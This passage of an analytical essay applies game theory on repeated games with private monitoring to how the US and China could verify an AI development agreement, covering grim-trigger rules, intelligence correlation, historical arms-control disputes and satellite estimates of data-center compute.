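Other cases looked much worse at first. *Finite memory and imperfect monitoring* (Cole and Kocherlakota, 2005) shows that in some versions of the repeated prisoners' dilemma, limiting memory all but eliminates cooperation, even though players with unlimited memory could sustain some. The result threatened to make Theorem 1 much less useful, since a guarantee that rules with bounded recall survive private monitoring is worth little if such rules achieve nothing in the first place. In 2006 Mailath and Morris still described how much players lose from bounded recall as unknown. The one-period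 rule, which has bounded recall, sustains a good deal of cooperation with the running example's numbers, but a collapse could not be ruled out in other cases.

Cole and Kocherlakota had also required the rules to be strongly symmetric, so that both players must take the same action after any history of readings. Hörner and Olszewski (2009) concluded in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* that the collapse resulted from a further restriction of this kind rather than from limited memory itself. They proved a folk theorem for imperfect public monitoring in which players use only finite memory, and extended it to private monitoring that is close to public.

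An earlier draft, Hörner and Olszewski (2006), *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, describes how players can manage without a long memory. They alternate between two phases. In a long regular phase, they respond to readings much as players with unlimited memory would. In a short communication phase, they use their actions to encode how well each should do in the next regular phase. Players need to look back only as far as the last two communication phases, because the code sums up everything earlier that still matters.

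Much of the proof deals with the difficulty of communicating through actions. A player may misread a message, so the players repeat each one many times. Sending a message also affects payoffs, because the players send it by advancing or restraining. The players therefore agree to a public lottery that, with a small probability, triggers later rewards that exactly offset these effects. As δ rises, the players need a finer code and more repetitions, so the required memory grows without limit.

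The draft's conditions are demanding. Players need a public lottery in every period, and different combinations of actions must produce statistically distinct readings. Two states with two choices each have four combinations, so there must be at least four possible readings, but the running example has only two. Richer evidence would show who had probably cheated, and the states could then punish the probable cheater by giving the other side a temporary advantage instead of both abandoning restraint.

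The draft's equilibria also leave some players indifferent at certain points, so the extension to private monitoring could not simply rely on Theorem 1. Mailath and Olszewski add that such indifference makes the rules depend on the fine details of the monitoring. Governments that misjudged how their intelligence services' errors were related would follow the wrong rules. Mailath and Olszewski wanted a stronger kind of robustness, in which the same conduct remains an equilibrium under any small departure from public readings.

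*Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) claimed a folk theorem for monitoring that is both almost public and almost perfect, but the proof wrongly assumed that the rules it used had bounded recall. Mailath and Morris acknowledged the mistake in 2006 and referred readers to a weaker result in a textbook by Mailath and Larry Samuelson. Theorem 1 does not depend on the faulty proof. Mailath and Olszewski (2011) closed the gap by constructing new rules. They first show that, under perfect monitoring, rules with bounded recall and essentially strict incentives can support payoffs close to any that give each player more than it could secure alone. The same rules still work when the readings are slightly inaccurate and slightly private, provided that the two sides' errors remain highly correlated.

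For two players who want to cooperate in every period, the construction is short. In the running example, each state restrains if both did the same thing last period and advances if only one of them advanced. After a lone violation, both states advance for one period and then return to restraint. With perfect readings, the violator gains 1 and loses 2δ, so the rule deters cheating whenever δ is above one half.

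Unlike the rule based on good and bad readings, this one does not become more fragile as the states become more patient. At δ = 0.9, if later mismatches are rare, a state that is supposed to show restraint will do so as long as the chance that its rival has read something different is below about 22%. That threshold rises toward 25% as δ approaches 1. Mailath and Olszewski call rules with this property patiently strict, and it means the same standard of closeness can work for all patient players. But the rule needs readings that almost always reveal what each state did, and the intelligence services in the running example miss half of all lone violations.

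Mailath and Olszewski use the calendar to reach other divisions of the gains. In a prisoners' dilemma, the players might treat every tenth period as an announcement. If nothing has gone wrong since the last announcement, both take their agreed actions, which starts another round of cooperation. If something has gone wrong, both advance, which signals that they should keep advancing until the next announcement. Neither can end the punishment alone, since a restart requires both to take their agreed actions in the same announcement period. With perfect monitoring, one violation can therefore end cooperation permanently, even though the players never condition their actions on anything more than ten periods back.

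## Why do long memories and permanent punishments fail?

Grim trigger has the longest memory a rule can have. With public readings, it is a strict equilibrium of the running example for any δ above about 0.59. At δ = 0.9, a state loses about 2.8 if it advances when it should restrain, and 1 if it restrains when it should advance. The one-period rule has much thinner margins, 0.57 and 0.22. But when readings are slightly private, grim trigger fails and the one-period rule survives, even though grim trigger has the larger margins.

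Permanent punishment is also the worse rule to begin with, worth about 1.05 per period against 1.61, and its value falls as states become more patient. The first false alarm arrives after ten periods on average, regardless of patience, but more patient states give more weight to the periods after it, when the payoff is zero. The average payoff drops to 0.34 at δ = 0.98 and to 0.18 at δ = 0.99. In a 2005 draft of their paper, Mailath and Morris note that it tends to zero as δ approaches 1.

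### How a punishing state loses confidence

Suppose the two sides' readings match even more often than in the earlier example of mostly shared errors. Washington shows restraint, reads "bad", and is 99% sure that Beijing has read "bad" too. It begins to advance, as grim trigger requires, and its next reading is "good".

That good reading is weak evidence about whether Beijing is advancing. If Beijing is advancing too, the probability of a good reading is *r* = 0.3. If Beijing missed the alarm and is still restraining, only one state has advanced, and the probability is *q* = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the reading raises the odds that Beijing is still restraining by a factor of *q*/*r*, or 5/3. If Beijing was still restraining, it has almost certainly read "good" as well, so it will go on restraining in the next period. Every further good reading therefore multiplies the odds by about 5/3.

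| Good readings in a row since Washington began to punish | Chance that Beijing is still restraining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | 82% |

Whether Washington should keep punishing depends on these chances and on the values below, which assume that δ = 0.9 and that the readings nearly always match.

| Washington, having begun to punish | Beijing still restraining | Beijing advancing |
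|---|---|---|
| goes on advancing | 5.45 | 0 |
| returns to grim trigger's cooperative mode | 10.53 | −1.82 |

Washington does better by returning to restraint once the chance that Beijing is still restraining exceeds about 26%. It reaches that point after seven or eight good readings, and after nine the odds are even. Grim trigger still requires Washington to advance, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium.

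Closer agreement between the two intelligence services delays this drift in beliefs but cannot stop it. If Washington's initial doubt were one in a million, 26 good readings would be enough to cause the problem. Only public monitoring, where the doubt is exactly zero, would rule it out.

Mailath and Morris show that with two possible readings, the failure depends on *q* being larger than *r*. If *r* were larger, a good reading during punishment would suggest that the rival was advancing too, and grim trigger would still work when readings are close enough to public. In an arms agreement, though, *q* would naturally be larger, since two secret programs should leave more traces than one.

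*Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2008) developed a way to test such rules by computer. For each mode of a rule, the method calculates the full range of beliefs a player could hold, then checks whether obeying the rule is the player's best choice at both ends of that range. One of the paper's examples is close to the running one, with δ = 0.9 and chances of a good reading of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.3, but it has different payoffs. Each player's reading departs from a common underlying result 2.5% of the time, so the two readings differ in about 5% of periods. Under grim trigger, a punishing player can become almost 93% sure that the other is still cooperating, but is willing to punish only if that probability is no more than about 27%. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium only if both players start out punishing, and then they never cooperate.

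The one-period rule, which Phelan and Skrzypacz call tit-for-tat, passes the same test. It fails when the individual error rises to 4%, which makes the readings differ in nearly 8% of periods. A player with a good reading may then be only 88% sure that the other will cooperate, but needs to be about 92% sure.

### Finer detail can break the rule too

Even when *r* is larger than *q*, grim trigger may fail if one side's readings contain more detail than "good" or "bad". Mailath and Morris split one player's good reading into two kinds. The numbers below illustrate their example with a case in which Washington has advanced and its good readings also record whether known Chinese sites look quiet or busy.

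| Washington's reading | Chance if Beijing restrained | Chance if Beijing advanced |
|---|---|---|
| good, sites quiet | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| good, sites busy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Here *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, so a good reading on average suggests that Beijing is advancing. But a quiet reading doubles the odds that Beijing is restraining. If Washington starts with a 1% belief that Beijing is restraining, six quiet readings in a row raise it to 39%, well above the level at which Washington would rather stop punishing.

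Under grim trigger, quiet and busy readings both count as "good", but the difference between them still matters when Washington works out what Beijing is doing. The definition of closeness does not prevent this. It requires a reading to be a reliable guide to what the rival has read, but puts almost no limit on what the details of that reading imply about what the rival has done.

### The general result

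Theorem 3 of the 2006 paper extends this argument from grim trigger to a large class of rules. It covers strict equilibria of the public game that have a finite number of modes and are "separating". A rule is separating if, for some endless sequence of readings, two sides that have fallen into different modes never return to the same mode and repeatedly choose different actions, even though both see the same readings. Grim trigger is separating because, under an endless run of good readings, a restraining state goes on restraining and a punishing state goes on punishing. A rule with bounded recall cannot be separating, because enough matching readings always return the two sides to the same mode.

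The theorem also requires at least one side's private readings to be "rich". When each state has two possible actions, this means that the readings that count as "good" and those that count as "bad" each include some that point towards restraint by the rival and others that point towards an advance. With more actions, a mixture of readings in the right proportions may also meet the condition. Intelligence reports probably meet it easily, since two reports with the same verdict seldom contain the same details. The plain two-reading version of the running example does not meet it, and grim trigger fails there only because *q* exceeds *r*.

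Mailath and Morris prove that, under a richness condition, a separating rule is not an equilibrium of any private game sufficiently close to the public one. They assume that every private reading translates into some public value, which they call strong closeness, and that any combination of translated readings can occur. The required closeness does not depend on how likely the two sides are to fall into different modes, as long as they can.

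The proof has to overcome an apparent circularity. Making Washington doubt its own mode takes a long series of readings, and Washington must be confident throughout about how Beijing's mode responds to them. That confidence requires the two sides' readings to be very close to each other. But closer readings also reduce Washington's initial doubt, so the series must be even longer, which seems to require still closer readings.

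Mailath and Morris escape by using a cycle:

1. They find a finite sequence of readings that returns each of several modes to itself, including Washington's actual mode and a different one that Beijing might be in. Any other mode that could still arise ends up among these by the end of the sequence.
2. Richness lets them choose the private details within the sequence so that Washington's evidence favors the idea that Beijing is in the different mode.
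3. Each repetition then raises the odds of that idea by at least a fixed factor. The length of the cycle does not depend on the initial doubt, so a smaller doubt only means more repetitions.
4. Eventually Washington is almost certain that Beijing is in the other mode. Because the public equilibrium is strict, Washington would then gain by acting as that mode prescribes, and its own mode prescribes something else.

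For grim trigger with *q* above *r*, the cycle is a single good reading.

The theorem does not cover some rules with unbounded recall because they are not separating. Mailath and Morris construct one in which two modes can stay apart forever while prescribing the same action. This rule also fails, but for a different reason, and they know of no such rule that survives. They therefore describe bounded recall as "essentially" the only behavior that can coordinate two sides in these games.

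### Forgiving the first alarm

False alarms greatly reduce the payoff from grim trigger, so an obvious amendment is to forgive the first one. Under a two-strike rule, each state restrains until its second bad reading, then advances forever. With public readings and the running example's numbers, this is a strict equilibrium worth 15.5 to each state, up from 10.5 under grim trigger. Mailath and Morris show in the 2005 draft that the two-strike rule never remains an equilibrium in nearby private games, whether or not *q* exceeds *r*.

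This time the trouble builds up while both sides are cooperating. Suppose each kind of mismatch occurs in 1% of periods and Washington has had a long run of good readings. Beijing alone may have read "bad" during the run. After about 90 periods, Beijing is as likely to have one strike as none, and Washington can't tell which from Beijing's behavior, because a state restrains in either case. If Washington now reads "bad", it has one strike and is supposed to go on restraining. But Beijing has probably read "bad" as well, and if that was its second strike, it is about to advance. After a long enough run, Washington considers this so likely that it would rather advance too.

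A different version punishes only after two bad readings in a row. It survives only if *q* is no larger than *r* and *p*(1 − *p*) is at least *q*(1 − *q*), and the running example fails both conditions. If Washington's readings alternate between good and bad, the rule never triggers punishment. Yet each good-bad pair has a chance of 0.25 if Beijing is advancing alone and only 0.09 if both are restraining, so every pair nearly triples the odds that Beijing is advancing.

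### How much do rare histories matter?

The histories that make grim trigger fail are improbable. When both states are punishing, nine good readings in a row occur with probability 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002. One more bad reading along the way would remove nearly all of Washington's doubt, because Beijing would almost certainly have seen it too.

A government that followed grim trigger without reconsidering it would therefore lose very little. With a 1% initial doubt, the option to abandon punishment after a long run of good readings is worth less than 0.0001 to Washington when punishment begins. On these numbers, someone who wanted only a rule that neither side could improve on by more than a trivial amount could still accept grim trigger. False alarms reduce Washington's payoff by far more, so they are a much better reason to reject the rule than belief drift is.

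The bad histories become more common when the two sides' readings match less often. With the mostly shared errors from the earlier example, Washington has a 10% doubt after a bad reading, and three good readings in a row are then enough to make it want to stop punishing. That would happen about once in every 27 times it began to punish. Even so, the option to stop is worth only about 0.01.

Mailath and Morris found that repairing the rule just where it fails seems to require further changes, which destroy the link with the public game. The running example suggests why. If a punishing state could return to restraint after eight good readings in a row, punishment would no longer be permanent, because the readings nearly always match and both states would usually reach the eighth together. A state that had seen seven could then raise the chance of an eighth from 0.3 to 0.5 by restraining one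 period early. It would lose 1 by doing this and gain about 1.9, so it would not wait for the eighth reading.

Moving the restart to the seventh reading creates the same problem at the sixth, and the same problem arises for every earlier restart down to one after two good readings. The one-period rule, which restarts after one good reading, holds because the punishment is then too short to be worth ending early.

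### Other rules, and other kinds of closeness

Theorem 3 concerns whether a rule from the public game still works when readings are private. It does not establish how much cooperation other rules could achieve. Mailath and Morris cite work by V. Bhaskar, Eric van Damme and Jeffrey Ely in which players approximate trigger rules by randomizing. Sugaya (2012) went much further and proved a folk theorem for general private monitoring, where the two sides may lack even approximate common knowledge of what has happened.

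So the failure of grim trigger does not rule out cooperation, even between states with long memories. But knowing that some equilibrium exists is of limited help to two governments, because they have to know which one they are in. An agreement sets a particular rule, such as permanent withdrawal or sanctions that expire. Mailath and Morris defend their focus on given rules partly because people who apply the theory also propose and test particular ones. They also think their results make public communication more important, since the players in their model can communicate only through their actions.

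*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya and Takahashi, 2010) shows that even a short memory may not be enough when the readings match only on average. In its example, which resembles the two agencies' chip estimates, both players measure the same quantity with a small error. A player whose measurement falls just below the cutoff for a bad reading thinks there is about an even chance that the other player's is above it.

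That is well above the 28% doubt that the one-period rule allows at δ = 0.9, so a state just below the cutoff would ignore its bad reading. Its rival can foresee this, so the rival ignores readings slightly further below the cutoff, and the same reasoning then applies to still lower readings. Sugaya and Takahashi prove that, with two players and two public readings that are both always possible, this kind of monitoring can make almost any rule that relies on coordinated responses fail. Belief-free equilibria, which do not depend on guessing the other side's reading, can still hold if players are patient enough.

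## Does intelligence on a rival's AI program fit this model?

In the model of Mailath and Morris, each period produces one signal about what all the players did together, and each player gets its own copy, perhaps slightly garbled. Two firms that follow the same market price are roughly in this position, but two intelligence services are not, because each watches the other side. American satellites photograph Chinese data centers and Chinese satellites photograph American ones, while each government already knows what it did itself.

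Each government's intelligence concerns the other's program, so an American report that China is honest does not contradict a Chinese report that the United States is cheating. To coordinate, the two governments need a shared picture of both reports, but each has only its own and must guess the other. Coordination therefore depends on how accurately each government guesses what the other has read about its program.

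### Building the shared reading from two separate ones

Suppose each service raises a false alarm about an honest rival in 5% of periods and detects a secret training run about 47% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The overall verdict is "good" if neither service raises an alarm.

| What the two states did | Chance that neither service raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| Both restrained | 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 |
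| One advanced | 0.95 × 0.53 ≈ 0.50 |
| Both advanced | 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.28 |

These chances are close to the 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 of the running example, so it could describe two intelligence services that watch each other's countries. If someone published both services' findings, the two states could still follow the one-period rule, restraining after a good verdict and advancing after a bad one.

Now suppose that nobody publishes anything. Both states have restrained, but the American service wrongly reports a secret Chinese run. The verdict is bad and both states should advance, yet Beijing knows this only if it can work out what the Americans saw. With these numbers and δ = 0.9, Washington will carry out the punishment only if the chance that Beijing goes on restraining is below about 11%. (The limit was 28% in the running example. Two secret programs are slightly easier to notice here, so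 punishment lasts longer and Washington has more reason to end it early.)

Beijing advances because of its own false alarms only 5% of the time, so it has to foresee about 88% of American alarms, including the false ones. If it foresees none, Washington is 95% sure that Beijing will keep restraining itself, and Washington ignores its own reading, as it did when errors were independent. Beijing must also rarely predict an alarm that doesn't occur. Even if it foresees 90% of American alarms, it can make this mistake in at most about six of every thousand periods without an alarm. Otherwise it would be too unsure that Washington was about to advance.

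Separate readings have an advantage over a single reading of "good" or "bad" because they have four combined outcomes: no alarm, an alarm about China, an alarm about the United States, or alarms about both. That meets the minimum number of outcomes in Hörner and Olszewski's construction. If both states knew the outcome, they could also penalize only the suspected state.

### When a state does not know how its rival has read it

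In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) study this problem in conflicts between states. They define a misperception as an incorrect reading of a rival's action, and a misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the rival has perceived.

In their model, two states meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. A normal state prefers peace if it expects peace in return, whereas a bad state is always hostile. The second state to move sees the first move imperfectly, and a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile. The payoffs differ from the prisoners' dilemma because a normal state does not want to exploit a peaceful rival.

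This example illustrates how one error can spread. Each state starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is bad, and a peaceful move looks hostile 5% of the time. Each state gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, it gets 0.5 and the peaceful one gets −1. With these values, a normal state that moves first chooses peace as long as its suspicion is below about 47%.

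Washington moves first, peacefully, and Beijing misreads the move as hostile. By Bayes' rule, Beijing's suspicion rises from 10% to 69%, so it opens the next round with a hostile move. Washington doesn't know that Beijing misread it, so it can't tell whether the hostile move is a response to such an error or comes from a bad state. Its suspicion rises to 53%, which is above the limit, so it turns hostile too. The two states then remain in conflict permanently, although both would prefer peace.

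If Washington had known about the misreading, it would have expected the hostile reply, and its suspicion would have stayed at 10%. It would have kept offering peace until Beijing read an offer correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states are certain to settle into peace eventually when misreadings are public. But a single private misreading at the start can cause permanent conflict.

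The players in this model care only about the current round, so conflict may be harder to escape in the model than in practice. A patient government could accept a small loss now to test whether its rival wanted peace. Short memories can also help. If each state remembers only its rival's last opening move, misreadings still start conflicts, but the states return to peace at regular intervals, because a state that cannot remember how a conflict began eventually treats it as weak evidence about its rival.

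### Earlier applications to agreements

Trade agreements have the same two-way structure. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) models two countries that have promised low protection but can raise hidden trade barriers. Each country gets noisy private evidence about the other's barriers, and the errors are independent, so the monitoring is far from almost public. Park's example is American negotiators pressing China on piracy, where neither side may know what the other really believes about China's efforts.

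Park's countries can still cooperate because tariffs are visible. A country that suspects hidden barriers imposes an open tariff, and its partner then knows that punishment has begun. This works only if the country has no reason to misreport its suspicions. A tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so the tariff war that follows must hurt that country just enough to leave it indifferent between imposing the tariff and not imposing it.

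A third party can remove this constraint. If the World Trade Organization judges whether a violation has occurred, the evidence that triggers punishment becomes public, and the countries can choose punishments of any length. Park finds that this is likely to help most when the evidence is fairly accurate. In that case, the best punishment is brief and falls only on the suspected country.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) reaches a related result for firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. A public rating of each firm's honesty can support cooperation, and so can a platform on which firms report their private beliefs about one another.

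Research on arms control has mostly focused on questions other than whether two sides' readings match. Wittman analyzes agreements with imperfect verification and finds, among other paradoxes, that states use verification technology less often when it is better. In Coe and Vaynman's basic model, one state watches and the other may arm. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states may arm, but Coe and Vaynman focus on why arms control is rare.

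Game theorists have also begun to model AI agreements, usually with evidence that both sides share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies a pause in AI development in which any discovery of a secret program is true and public. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025), a working paper, gives a condition under which a trigger rule sustains cooperation in repeated play, but leaves false alarms as an open problem. No published work appears to apply almost-public monitoring to AI, so the calculations here extend general theorems to a case for which nobody has yet tested them.

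### Four tests for a source of evidence

The theory suggests four questions to ask about any kind of evidence on a rival's AI program:

1. Would different watchers get the same reading?
2. Can the watched state predict that reading?
3. Does the reading separate compliance from breach?
4. Does it come in time for a response?

Agreement among watchers matters most when several states have to respond together. If the United States and its allies plan to withhold chips from a violator, an ally that reads "bad" but expects the others to have read "good" will hesitate to withhold chips alone. Mailath and Morris's definition fits this case with little change, because all the allies are reading the conduct of the same state. Asking whether watchers would agree is also useful when only two states are involved. If any competent service would reach the same verdict on a site, the watched state can reach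 it too by examining the site as an outsider would.

A watched state knows whether it is keeping the agreement, but it may still be unable to predict what its rival will conclude. When both sides comply, every alarm is false, so a state that expects its rival to reach the correct conclusion will fail to predict any of them. To predict alarms, it needs to know what its program looks like from outside and how its rival interprets what it sees.

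Even a perfectly shared reading is useless if it is equally likely after compliance and after breach. For example, a photograph may show a data center but not what its chips are doing. In the running example, the one-period rule stops deterring a lone violation if the violation goes unnoticed more than 64% of the time. But the rule already fails at about 56%, because above that rate a state that is supposed to punish would rather restrain alone and hope for a good reading.

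Even certain evidence can fail to deter cheating if it arrives too late. Under grim trigger with δ = 0.9, honest cooperation is worth 20. A state that advances for eleven periods before anyone notices collects about 20.6, even if it gets nothing afterwards. Detection after ten periods or fewer would still deter it.

Gan's model shows why the time available to detect a secret program may shrink during an AI agreement. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits until month 12, it needs only 8.6 months, and at month 24 only 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a secret program would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the visible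 gap between the two countries had not changed.

Discoveries in this model arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a shorter window requires a higher rate for the same chance. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. That takes about 0.032 discoveries per month at the start of the pause and 0.067 at month 24. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start of the pause, so nearly equal rivals have the least time to respond. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

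### What brings readings together or drives them apart

Watchers tend to get matching readings when they all observe one large physical object with similar sensors. This holds even if the sensors are poor, because similar sensors produce similar errors.

Published data can also help the watched state predict what its rival observes. Wasil and colleagues report that the Open Nuclear Network, a private organization, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The Chinese government can buy the same images. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a more formal arrangement, an international network of 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests. When many governments work from the same measurements, each can at least check what evidence the others have.

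Human sources have the opposite effect, because an informant usually talks to one government. But they may be among the few ways to detect a hidden research project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes interviews with researchers, intercepted communications, financial records and sting operations against people willing to join a covert project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cyber espionage and notes that a developer's internal models are harder to assess than its released ones.

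Such sources often work only while the watched state is unaware of them. If Beijing learned that an engineer was reporting to Washington, it would remove the engineer. Wasil and colleagues list electricity data obtained through espionage as a possible way to find large data centers. Here too, Beijing may know how much power a site draws without knowing that Washington knows. When Washington protects a source better, Beijing is less able to foresee an alarm that comes from it.

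Outsiders cannot easily judge how much a government learns from all its sources together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says it is hard to estimate from public information the smallest hidden data center that intelligence agencies could detect by combining their methods. A rival's intelligence services will know more than the public, but they face the same kind of uncertainty.

Deception affects the four tests differently. If China disguises a secret data center as a warehouse, every foreign satellite may record a warehouse, and Beijing knows this in advance. The reading is shared and predictable, but it no longer separates compliance from breach. If Beijing instead feeds a false report to one American informant, it knows what reading Washington is likely to get, but Washington's allies may get a different one.

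Governments can also draw different conclusions from the same measurements. Daley describes a dispute over whether a country could hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This does weaken the seismic waves, but how much that mattered depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. An agency that shares its raw data may still leave its rival unsure what the agency has concluded.

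### Soviet tests, a Siberian radar and Iraqi weapons

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, but much of their experience came from tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries these waves more efficiently, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Analysts knew about the difference but disagreed for years about how much to correct for it.

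In the 1980s, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That year each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

Moscow knew the true size of each test, but the American verdict also depended on a correction that American experts disputed. A biased correction would have done less harm to coordination if both sides had known it. Moscow could then have predicted which legal tests would look illegal, and either kept them smaller or expected the complaint. Disclosing the method can therefore help coordination more than improving it, although a bad method still leads to honest conduct being punished.

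The problem was different in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government insisted it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

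Both governments could see the radar but disagreed publicly about its purpose. In the theory's terms, this was not a failure of correlation, because Washington announced its verdict openly. Moscow therefore knew that the United States had read "bad" and could prepare for a response. The dispute did make it harder for Washington to convince third parties, who had to judge what the radar was for. A large data center that could serve either permitted or forbidden work might cause the same kind of dispute.

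Before the Iraq War, American and British intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had banned weapons, and they were wrong. In October 2002, the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program.

The agreement came partly from shared sources rather than independent confirmation. Claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, and the resulting reports reached both Washington and London. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main American judgments were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. There had been some dissent, notably from the State Department's intelligence bureau on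 the nuclear program.

Shared assumptions pushed the agencies in the same direction. Baker recounts that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite international inspections, which then concentrated on declared sites. After this came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, analysts tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Agencies in several countries had underestimated Iraq's program, and that mistake helped lead them to overestimate it later.

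The governments that joined the invasion of Iraq could act together more easily because they read the intelligence the same way, but the alarm was false. Iraq could not easily foresee that alarm, because officials in Baghdad could know that the mobile laboratories did not exist without knowing what a defector in Germany had said about them.

Estimates of a rival's technical progress can go wrong in the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the hasty development of the atomic bomb. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI progress. If the United States and its allies shared such an overestimate, they might respond together to a Chinese advance that had not happened. Chinese leaders,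 knowing how far their own program had progressed, could see the response as unprovoked aggression.

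## Do all sides see the same data centers?

Many governments and companies have satellites that can photograph large data centers. Private firms sell such images from about $15 per square kilometer, and the European Space Agency provides lower-resolution ones for free. Rivals can look at the same building through similar cameras, so satellite images are the most promising source of almost-public evidence on AI programs, at least for sites large enough to recognize.

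### What an image shows

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes how analysts identify a data center. The main hall, which holds the chips, is usually the largest building on the site and often has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look much the same, so analysts study the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research organization, which keeps a public database of AI data centers, looks for a combination of features:

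- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either beside the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually a row of boxes along the side of the building;
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

These features vary. Chinese substations are often in their own buildings, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans.

A data center is easiest to monitor during construction, as workers clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and install the cooling and electrical equipment. Free images with a resolution of ten meters show cleared land and new buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters or finer. Pictures of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may also show where the rows of computer racks will stand.

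Once the building is finished, there is much less to see, and analysts have to judge from small details whether it is running. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) inferred that some buildings at a site in Inner Mongolia were running from water vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghosts around some fans. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan looks slightly different in each. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, Epoch noticed what looked like snow in some of the fan holes. Warm air from running units would have melted it, so those units were probably off.

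### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans, based on specifications for hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

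where IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model's estimate of their combined capacity is 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

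Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch had adjusted the model to fit such data. Epoch expects four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Errors can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. When Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

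Estimating computing capacity from power is harder because it depends on which chips are inside. Epoch usually infers the chip type from who owns the chips and what that company could have bought by the time the building opened, and sometimes also from the company's own statements. In one entry quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch concludes that 110,000 Nvidia chips are operating, based partly on the site's turbines, which look connected, and partly on posts by Elon Musk.

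Analysts compare different chips using the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its entries for *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Google Omaha*. The last row is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in Epoch's database.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Chips that Epoch assumes |
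|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | several types of Google TPU |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | Nvidia |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power, but Epoch estimates that Zhangbei has only 40% of Horinger's computing capacity because it assumes Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An agency that had the same images but assumed Huawei chips would put Zhangbei at about 80,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000.

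The figure for Horinger is also rough. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Images cannot show how full the racks are, so Epoch relies on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.

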